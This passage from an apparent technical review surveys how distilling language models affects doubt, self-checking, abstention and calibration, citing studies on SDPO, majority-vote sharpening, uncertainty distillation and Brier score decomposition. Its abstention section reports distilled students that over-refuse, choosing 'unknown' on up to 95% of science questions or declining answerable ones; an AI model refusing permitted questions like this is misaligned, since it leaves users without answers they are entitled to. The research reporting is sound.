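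On-policy training had a similar effect. Kim and colleagues compared the self-distillation method SDPO with GRPO, which has no teacher. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, and the model used slightly more doubt words. SDPO with the full solution cut accuracy by about 40%, and the model used far fewer doubt words. Hiding the reasoning part of the solution from the teacher reduced the accuracy loss but didn't eliminate it. The relative drop was 12% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and 46% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3.

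The training signal helps explain this, because it was strongest where the student began to reconsider. The KL divergence between student and teacher averaged 0.076 per token, but it reached 0.52 at one form of "Hmm" and was above average for every doubt word measured. When the developers also updated the teacher during training, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further, because each more confident student became the next teacher.

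One AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, reading each row and column as a number, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The model trained with SDPO derived that each column's digits must sum to 9, and multiplied the ten options for each column to get 1,000. It checked only the example given in the problem, which met both conditions. Testing another of the grids it had counted, such as 999 above 000, would have exposed the mistake, because those columns add up to 270. The model trained with GRPO also derived that the top row's digits must sum to 8, and reached the correct answer, 45.

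Shorter reasoning helps on some tasks. In chemistry, SDPO improved accuracy faster than GRPO while producing much shorter responses. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of questions. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions come from the same types. The math training set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests use new ones.

They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 math problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO soon scored well on the training problems with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unfamiliar competition problems, SDPO hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. A model that does one narrow job may lose little by checking less, but tests on that job won't show how it handles an unusual case.

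### Whether the words of doubt matter

These words may be only stylistic. Guided solutions are also shorter and leave out failed attempts, so a student trained on them might do worse simply because it has learned to stop early.

Kim and colleagues tested this causally by penalizing the model during GRPO training whenever it wrote one of the ten words, even in a correct solution. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This shows that suppressing the words can do harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of removing them from the effect of shortening the responses. The penalty also discouraged useful steps in correct solutions, since a model may write "check" just before checking something. Penalizing ten equally common words with no connection to doubt would have been a useful comparison.

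They also point out that the use of doubt words changed 30 to 40 times more than that of the average word. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most words appear less than once per solution and so can't drop by 12 uses, as the doubt words did on average.

Another of their experiments suggests that doubt words alone do little to protect the student's accuracy. They told the teacher, which still had the solution, to include as much uncertainty as possible. Its use of doubt words rose from 4.7 to 10.1 per 1,000 tokens, but the student's accuracy still fell substantially. A teacher that has the solution can write "maybe" at any step, whether or not the student is likely to go wrong there.

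After SDPO, the DeepSeek model's wording changed, and its average entropy per token also fell, from 0.378 to 0.248. Kim and colleagues describe the same effect in Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, but its entropy fell only from 0.100 to 0.099.

A companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), removes one of the confounds, knowledge of the solution. The researchers told models to solve problems without expressing doubt, but didn't show them any solutions. They then trained each model on 800 of its own correct answers written this way. AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 50.0% to 30.0% for the 7-billion one. Accuracy also fell for three ordinary models, but the exam has only 30 questions, so a drop from 13.3% to 6.7% is a difference of two questions.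 The length of the reasoning might still explain these results.

The same study tested the effect of adding doubt. The researchers cut off failed attempts partway through, inserted a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. When they cut attempts at 90% of their length and added nothing, almost none did. The remark didn't identify the error, so being prompted to look again was enough. The researchers inserted it only into attempts they knew had failed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the remark would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

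That risk is real, because reasoning models' doubts are often misplaced. When four reasoning models questioned a step with no visible sign of an error, they were on a wrong path only 24.4% of the time on average. "Wait" is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of error, but it can still be useful if rechecking takes little compute and an unnoticed mistake would do serious harm. Listening in the tiger problem is worthwhile for the same reason.

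The experiments give good evidence that training away exploration and checking harms accuracy on hard, unfamiliar problems. They give weaker evidence that the words themselves are responsible, and they don't measure calibration. The students also still reason in writing, so applying the results to single-pass models is an extrapolation. A single-pass model has no text in which to reconsider, so it can check only through an action the surrounding system offers, such as calling a tool, asking the user, or handing the case to a slower model, as with the confidence thresholds described earlier.

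### Teaching a student when to check

A student can learn to check its work from training examples that contain checking. In the companion study, Kim and colleagues trained several models on 800 solutions from strong reasoning models, in which "wait" appeared an average of 77 times per solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by as much as 2.6 times for some ordinary models and fell for others. Before training, the models that improved gave words like "wait" a reasonable probability where the solutions used them.

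Checking can make a student's answers worse if it has copied the habit from its teacher but not the judgment behind it. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) found students that reached a correct answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. Other students guessed confidently when they lacked the necessary facts. Zhan and colleagues had tuned these teachers to make their students fail, so the examples show that these failures are possible but not how common they are in ordinary distillation.

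In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught models to check their reasoning more explicitly. They had models write out their reasoning, checked its factual claims against web searches, and labeled each step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers to remove or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. Models trained on these examples learned to write the labels themselves and to use them when answering.

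The team then used on-policy distillation to pass this behavior from larger models to smaller ones. Their main score is higher when an answer contains many facts and evidence supports a large share of them. For Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 60.6 to 63.2 after training on the labeled examples and to 66.1 after distillation. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 65.6 to 69.1 and then 70.6. Because the score also depends on factual knowledge, part of the gain from distillation may come from the larger teacher's knowledge of facts.

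The labels did affect what the models wrote. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the final answers got longer, and when they made the opposite change, the answers got shorter. This teacher wasn't given the answer in advance, so it could demonstrate how to treat a doubtful claim. But its students also reason in writing before they answer.

Written rules can give similar guidance to a model that doesn't reason before acting. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the records of 35 to 50 tasks that another model had attempted. The agent wrote programs to find common failures, read the relevant records and produced a page or two of rules. The researchers added the rules to the instructions of GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning turned off.

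In 13 of 22 runs in a simulated shop, the model tried to look up a customer's account with an invented email address. These attempts caused 17 of the 18 tool errors. Under the resulting rule, the model should check whether the customer has supplied a real email address, or a full name and postcode, and ask for one of these if not. The model doesn't need a calibrated probability to follow this rule, because it can check the conversation for the information.

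A follow-up study, *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), compared success rates with and without such rules.

| Task | No reasoning | No reasoning, with rules | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 83.3% | 71.3% |
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2% | 39.2% | 45.0% |
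| Spreadsheet editing | 39.3% | 51.3% | 61.3% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out many of the same things in every case, such as which diagnostic to run next, and that a developer can write these down once. In one telecom case, a customer had no service because of both a phone setting and an unpaid bill. None of the recorded runs included a payment, which the coding agent noticed by looking across all of them. With the agent's rule about billing, the model fixed both problems.

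The retail differences are small for a test of 40 tasks. The figures with reasoning come from the earlier study, which tested spreadsheet editing with different software. The rules also don't always help. In the earlier study, they lowered the retail success rate of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 60.0% to 55.8%.

Rules work best when a visible feature of the case shows that a check is needed. They are less useful when the model has to work through the case to discover that it is unusual, which may be why reasoning kept its advantage on telecom and spreadsheets. Most of the rules came from runs without reasoning. They record the coding agent's analysis of many past cases rather than a deliberating teacher's uncertainty about each one.

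The retail rule is also the closest these studies come to evidence on clarifying questions. Singh and colleagues report how often the model completed its tasks, but not how often it asked for information before and after receiving the rule. The model's higher success rate could come from better questions or from the other rules.

### Abstention before and after distillation

More studies have measured whether students decline to answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on questions that lacked a necessary fact. Before training, the model noted the missing fact in its reasoning in nearly four fifths of cases, yet it still invented an answer 42.7% of the time. Self-distillation cut the rate of invented answers to 15.2% after two training updates and 4.5% after ten.

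Before training, the model's internal activity already separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.96. Training mainly taught the model to act on that distinction. A student that rarely abstains may therefore still have the underlying information, and retraining may be enough to restore abstention.

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) also reports that students learned to abstain when a given passage didn't contain the answer to a question. They correctly abstained on 71.6% of unanswerable questions in one model family and 73.0% in the other, more often than their stronger teachers did. Between a quarter and a half of the training questions were unanswerable, so these students had a lot of practice abstaining.

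Ordinary distillation data may contain few such questions. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, distilled small models on about 52,000 general prompts and tested them on questions that invite stereotypes. In half of these questions, the text gives no basis for choosing between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". Where the original model had abstained reliably, the distilled models preserved a few percentage points less of this behavior than models trained on human-written answers to the same prompts.

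Without comparing repeated runs of the original model, a developer might mistake random variation for a small effect of distillation like this one. When Rath ran the least consistent original model twice with different random seeds, 27% of its abstentions turned into stereotyped answers.

Distillation can also increase abstention in the wrong places. One of Rath's students gave a definite answer to only 60% of a set of answerable questions, while the original model did so for 99%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found changes in both directions. Students of a reasoning teacher refused requests for private information more often, but too rarely refused questions about events after their training data ended.

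*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should treat self-checking and recognizing when evidence is insufficient as separate abilities to preserve. Rath's attempt to repair abstention shows why adding examples of refusal may not be enough. Training data with as little as 1% refusals taught student models to choose "unknown" whenever it was offered as an answer. They chose it on up to 95% of science questions for which it was never correct, but answered as accurately as the original model when Rath removed the option.

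## Training on the winning answer or on the spread of answers

Repeated sampling gives a developer many answers to each question, which the developer has to turn into a training label. A hard label is a single answer, while a soft label gives each answer a probability. Suppose many questions look alike to the student, and on each of them 60% of the teacher's samples are A and 40% are B. The developer could store these shares as a soft label, or use a hard label that is either a randomly picked sample or the most common answer.

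The student learns to put 60% confidence in A whether it trains on the shares or on random samples, but with random samples it needs many similar questions to do so.

Training on the most common answer teaches the student higher confidence than training on the spread of answers, and that confidence rises with the number of samples the developer counts. B, the less common answer, sometimes wins a small vote by chance, so the student still sees it occasionally, but it almost never wins a large one.

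| Samples in each vote | Student's confidence if 60% of samples say A | Student's confidence if 90% say A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% |

With 101 samples per vote, the student gives one answer nearly all the probability on both kinds of question, so an operator can hardly tell the two kinds apart by its confidence. If A is right as often as it appears in the samples, the student is overconfident by 38 percentage points on the first kind.

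Near-certainty can still be the better label. If the 40% are random errors by a model that usually solves the problem, A may be right 95% of the time, and 98% is much closer to that rate than 60% is.

### Distilling the majority answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained a model on the winning answers. They borrow psychology's terms for quick and deliberate thinking. System 1 is a language model that answers directly, and System 2 is any method that first writes intermediate text. The same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, was both the teacher, using System 2, and the student, using System 1.

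"Distilling System 2 into System 1" ran a System 2 method on questions without known answers, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the model to give the final answer directly. It filtered the training examples for consistency. One version sampled several answers to each question and kept the majority answer, or dropped the question if there was no majority. The other changed something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the options, and dropped the question if the answer changed.

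One task was to join the last letters of words, so that "Edgar Bob" becomes "rb". Another described a series of coin flips and asked whether the coin was still heads up. For both, the System 2 method rephrased the question before answering it. For trivia questions, some of which included an opinion that could bias the answer, the method first rewrote the prompt to remove irrelevant material. The table gives accuracy.

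| Task | Direct answer | System 2 | Distilled without the filter | Distilled with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | not reported | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a biasing opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| Trivia without one | 73.8% | 69.3% | 75.3% | 78.6% |

The letters student far surpassed its teacher, but much of the gain came from voting and practice on one narrow task rather than from the teacher's deliberation. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the majority of its own direct answers, it reached 69.5%. On coin flips, adding "Flip means reverse" to the prompt raised direct accuracy from 56.1% to 66.8%. Deliberation therefore helped partly by establishing what "flip" meant, which is the same in every question, so a student can learn it once.

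Distillation also worked for grading other models' responses, but it failed on complex math problems that need written reasoning. In those problems, each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the steps differ from problem to problem.

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and length but not confidence. Their filter improved accuracy but also removed signs of doubt. As in the arithmetic example, a narrow majority and a unanimous vote produce the same training pair, and questions with no majority are left out.

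Later work often includes the teacher's reasoning in the training data. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) trains on the full reasoning by default and compares this with training on final answers alone and on a mixture of both. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) used a model with a switchable reasoning mode. On three mathematics contests, the model averaged 67.7% with the mode on and 21.8% with it off. After distillation from the reasoning mode, it averaged between 50.8% and 55.7% with the mode off. Distillation from a teacher with reasoning off raised the average only to 23.8%. A model with its reasoning mode off can still write out its working, so these gains don't show that the reasoning now fits into a single pass.

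### Self-improvement as sharpening

Training a model on its own selected answers adds no outside information, so it is not obvious why it should help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain that it can help because models are often better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. Training on the responses a model judges best can make it produce such responses more often, a process they call sharpening.

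In the version they analyze, the model judges a response by the probability it gives the whole text. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the original model and $y^*(x)$ the response it considers most likely for question $x$. A student $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$P_x\bigl[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\bigr]\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

that is, if it gives the original model's favorite response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. With both numbers at zero, the student is certain of that response on every question, whether or not it is right.

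One way to sharpen a model is to draw $N$ responses, keep the one with the highest probability, and train on it. Another is reinforcement learning that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\bigr]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. If the original probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, $\beta=1$ turns them into 78%, 20% and 2%, and $\beta=0.1$ gives the first response more than 99.9%.

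Before $\beta$ gets that small, the lost spread can be recovered. Raising the sharpened probabilities to the power $\beta/(1+\beta)$ and rescaling them to add up to one gives back 60%, 30% and 10%. This is temperature scaling with the same temperature for every question, so a developer could fit the temperature on past answers. The same correction doesn't work after training on the winners of large votes, because questions with 60% and 90% agreement end up with almost the same confidence. However, real training may not reach the exact solution, and the formula applies to complete responses, including any written reasoning. A final answer reached through many different lines of reasoning could therefore end up less likely than an answer reached through one very likely line.

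A result by Huang and colleagues suggests that much of the certainty is unnecessary. If a model gives more than half its probability to one complete response, choosing the most likely token at each step will always produce that response. Under this method, a student that gives the response 55% probability produces the same output as one that gives it 99%, so a developer who only needs that response could stop sharpening early and keep some of the spread.

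They also prove that any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)$, where $y^*(x)$ is the favorite response to question $x$. If the favorite response has a probability of 2% on every question, this average is 50. Sharpening therefore needs the most samples where the original model is most spread out. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes need fewer.

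In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often improved accuracy over picking the most likely token at each step. Training on the chosen responses, which was tested on some of the model and task combinations, also helped. The researchers say that, in theory, a model can't be trained to do long step-by-step computation in a single pass, but that drawing many responses and choosing one is a different kind of computation. That distinction fits the failure on mathematics in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

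Developers also use majority votes as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model scores 1 if its answer matches the majority of its own samples and 0 otherwise. While A holds the majority, the expected reward is $\pi(A)$, so it is highest when the model always answers A. Repeated training on majority labels has a similar effect. With 25 samples per vote, a share of 60% becomes 85% after one round and more than 99.9% after two, if the student learns the frequencies exactly. If the 60% answer is wrong, the model ends up giving a wrong answer almost every time. CaOPD's targets, described earlier, don't have this problem when they are computed from correct attempts instead of matching ones.

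### Agreement among samples that share their errors

Votes are most informative when the voters make independent mistakes. Samples from one model come from the same network and training data, so the same error can appear in all of them. Drawing more samples measures more precisely how often the model's answers agree, but it doesn't reveal the shared error.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, measured how much this matters. For each factual question, they had Qwen2.5-7B give its most likely answer and 20 randomly sampled ones, and used the share of samples that agreed with the most likely answer as the model's confidence. They then trained a student to predict this share from the question alone. The student was the same model with small added modules and an output for the predicted share, and its answers stayed the same. They trained a second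 student on both these shares and 1,000 questions with checked answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Question set | Share of 20 samples | Student trained on shares | Student also trained on 1,000 checked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| Natural Questions | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| HotpotQA | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.845 |
| ParaRel | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.843 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.821 |
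| Average, weighted by size | 0.736 | 0.712 | 0.844 |

Agreement among samples predicts correctness very well on TriviaQA but barely better than chance on 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model presumably often repeats the same wrong answer on these questions. Increasing the number of samples from two to 20 raised the AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA only from 0.511 to 0.554.

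The student trained on shares reproduced both the strength and the weakness. Its average AUROC exceeded the chance level of 0.5 by about 90% as much as that of the 20 samples. The checked questions then raised its AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA to 0.821. A single pass over the question could therefore pick up patterns that predict the model's errors, although agreement among its answers hadn't revealed them.

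Distillation can also remove noise. When Ni and colleagues used only two samples per question, the shares had an average AUROC of 0.680, but the student trained on them reached 0.707. A share from two samples can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and the student averaged many such shares across similar questions.

### Distilling the spread into words or a distribution

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence in words, based on the spread of their sampled answers. They drew 100 samples for each of 20,000 questions, grouped matching answers and computed each group's share of the samples. They adjusted these shares to match the observed accuracy of the answers, then replaced each with one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They trained the model to write an answer followed by its phrase.

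| Model and test | AUROC: untrained model | AUROC: 20 samples | AUROC: student | Accuracy: untrained model | Accuracy: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

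In all four settings, the confidence the student stated with a single answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than 20 samples from the original model did. But the student had an advantage, because Hager and colleagues used the correct answers to adjust the shares and choose which answers to train on. Accuracy fell in all four settings, by up to 8 points. The students' most confident answers were right 76–83% of the time. If these are the answers marked "very high confidence", which stands for probabilities of 80–100%, the students were still somewhat overconfident.

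Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tried to preserve the whole distribution of answers. They sampled 32 answers per question and turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar answers lie close together. They then trained a small separate network to predict this distribution from the language model's internal activity at the end of the question. A wide predicted distribution indicates uncertainty before the language model has written anything.

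On TriviaQA, this student had an average AUROC of 0.708 across seven models, compared with 0.699 for the spread of the 32 samples. On open-ended questions from MMLU, it was slightly worse than the spread, at 0.623 against 0.647. One reason the student can match the samples is that they have no spread when a model repeats the same wrong answer 32 times, while the student can still predict some uncertainty if similar questions produced varied answers.

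The spread of the 32 samples is a fairly weak standard, though. Grouping the sampled answers by meaning and measuring entropy across the groups gave 0.804 on TriviaQA, well above the student's score.

The student was also better at predicting how much the answers varied than which answers were plausible. Its distribution could nearly always distinguish the model's own answer from an answer to an unrelated question. But when Phillips and colleagues used it to judge whether a particular answer was right, the AUROC was only between 0.52 and 0.62. When they used it to choose among four options on MMLU, it was right 29–36% of the time, against 25% by chance. In the arithmetic example, such a student might indicate that the answer is uncertain without identifying 18 as the main alternative to 12.

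### A failed plan and a partial rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, could learn to state such a confidence. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the method and success criteria before collecting data. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by that confidence.

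The plan included a filter that kept a question only if the most common answer was right, so that the student wouldn't learn false facts. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with a target of 5%. The remaining targets were almost all 95%, and the student learned to state high confidence everywhere. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The result counted as a failure under the pre-registered rules.

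Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, and accuracy was 49.7%. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence figures had an AUROC of 0.501, so the student had learned from the targets and not just from their format. Cacioli decided to drop the filter after the first test results and used the same test questions for both versions, so the improvement needs to be checked on new questions. The result also comes from one model and one training run.

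The successful student almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of the 494 answers it gave at 5%, 22.3% were right, and of the 498 it gave at 95%, 77.1% were right. Its average confidence is within half a point of its accuracy, so its overconfidence gap is close to zero. Its ECE is still about 18 points, because 5% is too low and 95% is too high. An operator could correct most of this error by reading "5%" as 22% and "95%" as 77%, but still couldn't tell which answers within each group were more likely to be right.

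The training data favor such extremes because in 85% of the questions, either all ten samples were right or none were. The way the model writes its answer also favors them, because it picks the most likely text at each step. If it gave a 60% probability to writing "95%" and 40% to writing "5%", it would always write "95%". Averaging the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, would give 59%, which might recover some gradation.

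Cacioli compares the student's 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples and concludes that the student kept 77.5% of their ability to discriminate. But 0.774/0.999 counts from zero, while a signal with no information scores 0.5. By that calculation, a coin flip would keep half. Counting from chance, the student kept

$$\frac{0.774-0.5}{0.999-0.5}\approx 55\%$$

of the samples' advantage.

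The near-perfect 0.999 probably arises because the signal is a count of the samples that match the answer key. The choice of test questions doesn't explain it. Cacioli took 17,944 TriviaQA questions, removed 524 that an earlier study had used, shuffled the rest and set aside 1,000 for testing, without selecting by difficulty. A system in use has no answer key, so it can only count how many samples agree with each other. Ni and colleagues measured 0.902 for such agreement on TriviaQA with a different model. If Gemma's agreement were equally informative, the student would have kept about 68% of the advantage.

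Some of the remaining loss comes from training the model to state its confidence, not from the limits of a single pass. A simple classifier using the original model's internal activations reached 0.805 on the same questions, and 0.837 when it used a middle layer. The student's stated confidence was less accurate than either, and it was much less useful on MMLU, where its AUROC was 0.616.

### Soft labels from a miscalibrated teacher

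Saving the teacher's probabilities preserves its uncertainty only if those probabilities reflect it. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) distilled Qwen2.5-7B into an 86-million-parameter student on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra problems. The teacher was badly overconfident, and so was the student trained on its probabilities.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
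|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's stated probabilities | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student trained on them | 48% | 26.6% | about 21 points |
| Probe reading the teacher's internal activity | 52% | 50.3% | about 2 points |
| Student trained on the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 points |

The probe is a small network trained to predict the correct option from the activity in all the teacher's layers. Its predictions were more accurate than the teacher's own answers and, on average, almost free of overconfidence. The student trained on them was much less overconfident than the first student. The teacher's internal activity was therefore a better guide to the correct option than the probabilities the teacher gave to the answer letters.

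Some of the improvement comes from the correct answers used to train the probe. The student trained on the probe had almost the same accuracy as one trained on correct answers alone (29.4% against 29.3%). Both accuracies are only about 9 points above chance, so none of these students could have been much use on algebra. Brown and Russell don't report the confidence of the student trained on correct answers alone, so it's unclear how much the probe added to calibration.

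Experiments with image classifiers also suggest that the teacher's calibration matters. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of student from 17 teachers on CIFAR-100. The teachers' calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the two kinds of student's accuracy, respectively, while the teachers' accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. This is a correlation among teachers that also differ in other ways, but softening the teachers' probabilities with a temperature raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points in six teacher–student pairs.

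They explain this by treating an overconfident soft label as a mixture of a calibrated one and a hard one. If the calibrated probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, mixing them equally with certainty in the first class gives 80%, 15% and 5%. The second class is still three times as likely as the third, but both contribute half as much to the training loss. This assumes the extra confidence goes to the correct class, which is reasonable for training images the teacher has learned well. On a question the teacher gets wrong, the extra confidence goes to a wrong answer.

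These experiments measured the student's accuracy but not its calibration. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, studied both in image classifiers and report that calibration passes from teacher to student independently of accuracy. They also found that the distillation temperature trades one against the other, so a developer who chooses the temperature for the best accuracy may lose some calibration.

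A single temperature can't restore distinctions the teacher never made, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, first retrain the teacher, rewarding it for spreading its probability on cases it gets wrong or finds hard. When the teacher still gets a case wrong, they move some of the probability from the wrong class to the right one. If it gives 80% to the wrong class and 10% to the right one, they move 40 percentage points under their settings, leaving 40% and 50%.

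The edited label is more accurate, but it no longer shows how well the teacher would do without access to the correct answers. The main experiments compare accuracy on five text-classification tasks, where the smaller of two students averaged 92.5%, against 91.6% for the best alternative. This gain doesn't show whether the student is less certain in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

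### Ensembles that agree or disagree

Even a perfectly accurate soft label may not show where the uncertainty came from. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose probabilities the developer averages. In one ensemble, every model might give A and B 50% each. In another, half the models might give A 99% and the other half B 99%. Both averages are 50–50, so a student trained on the average receives the same label in both cases.

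The difference matters for what to do next. The models in the first ensemble agree that the evidence doesn't settle the question, so the operator should look for more information about the case. In the second, each model finds the evidence clear but they read it differently, so more training data or a careful check might show which half is wrong. The two sources add up to the total uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{entropy of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

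Here $p_m$ is the distribution from model $m$, $M$ is the number of models and $\bar p$ is the average of the $M$ distributions. The total is 0.69 nats for both ensembles. In the first, all of it is average entropy. In the second, average entropy is 0.06 nats and disagreement is 0.64 nats, which add to 0.70 because of rounding.

In 2020, Andrey Malinin, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Mark Gales proposed ensemble distribution distillation as a way to keep this difference. Instead of a single set of probabilities, their student outputs a distribution over the probabilities an ensemble member might give. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which for two options is a curve over possible values of $p(A)$. Training raises the likelihood of each member's prediction separately. The curve becomes a narrow peak at 50% for the first ensemble, and has one peak near 0 and another near 100% for the second. Both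 curves average 50%, but their shapes show how much the members would disagree.

The same approach could apply to a language model that reasons about a question several times. As described earlier, a single run often ends with about 99% probability on whichever answer it reached. If the developer stores each run's final probabilities separately, a student model could learn to distinguish questions where every run ends in doubt from questions where confident runs contradict each other. Averaging the probabilities first removes this information.

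The student still has to predict disagreement from the question alone. Ensemble members tend to disagree most on unfamiliar inputs, but they have usually learned to give similar answers on their training data. If a developer distills the ensemble on that same data, the student gets few examples of strong disagreement and may predict agreement on unfamiliar inputs where the members would have disagreed.

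## How to measure what was lost

A student may be badly calibrated because its teacher was, because distillation introduced the fault, or because the student is too small to do better. Its calibration error alone can't distinguish these causes.

### Three models on the same questions

A developer can separate the causes of the student's overconfidence by testing three models on the same questions: the teacher with its search, the student, and a control. The control has the student's size, starting weights and training questions, but it trains on the correct answers instead of the teacher's outputs. The teacher's outputs are probably the cause if only the student is overconfident, but probably not if the control is equally overconfident.

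*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows why the control matters. Some students were better calibrated than their teacher, with about half its ECE on two text-classification datasets. A perfect copy could not have surpassed the teacher, so the paper attributes the improvement to side effects such as early stopping and the students' architecture. A control trained in the same way would have had the same side effects.

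Allahyar and colleagues ran a similar comparison while developing GLiDE. They trained one version on 125,000 correct answers and another on the teacher models' probabilities for the same examples. The first version reached 88.4% accuracy and the second 89.2%, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. They didn't compare the two versions' calibration, which this test requires.

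The full procedure has six steps.

1. Collect a few thousand questions with checkable answers that none of the models trained on. Divide them at random into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Run the teacher on every question. Save its answer and confidence, along with the probabilities it gave before searching.
3. Have the student and the control answer every question in one pass, without the option to decline.
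4. Mark each model's own answers as right or wrong, and compare its confidence with those marks.
5. Split each model's Brier score into its parts on the test set. Then correct each model's confidence using the fitting set, and compute the scores again.
6. Repeat the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples of the test questions, using the same resample for all three models. The spread of the differences shows how much could be due to chance.

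*Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the same number of resamples when it splits the Brier scores of language models' self-assessments. Resampling doesn't cover variation between training runs, so the developer should also train several copies of the student and the control.

### Splitting the Brier score

Group the answers by stated confidence. Let $p_k$ be the confidence in group $k$, $q_k$ the share of its answers that are right, $w_k$ the group's share of all answers, and $\bar y$ the overall accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in two steps. Within a group, the expected squared error is

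$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaged over the groups, the last term equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance of the $q_k$. The Brier score is therefore

$$\text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{base-rate uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is the average squared error in confidence, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$. Resolution is the variance of the $q_k$, weighted by group size, and base-rate uncertainty is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$.

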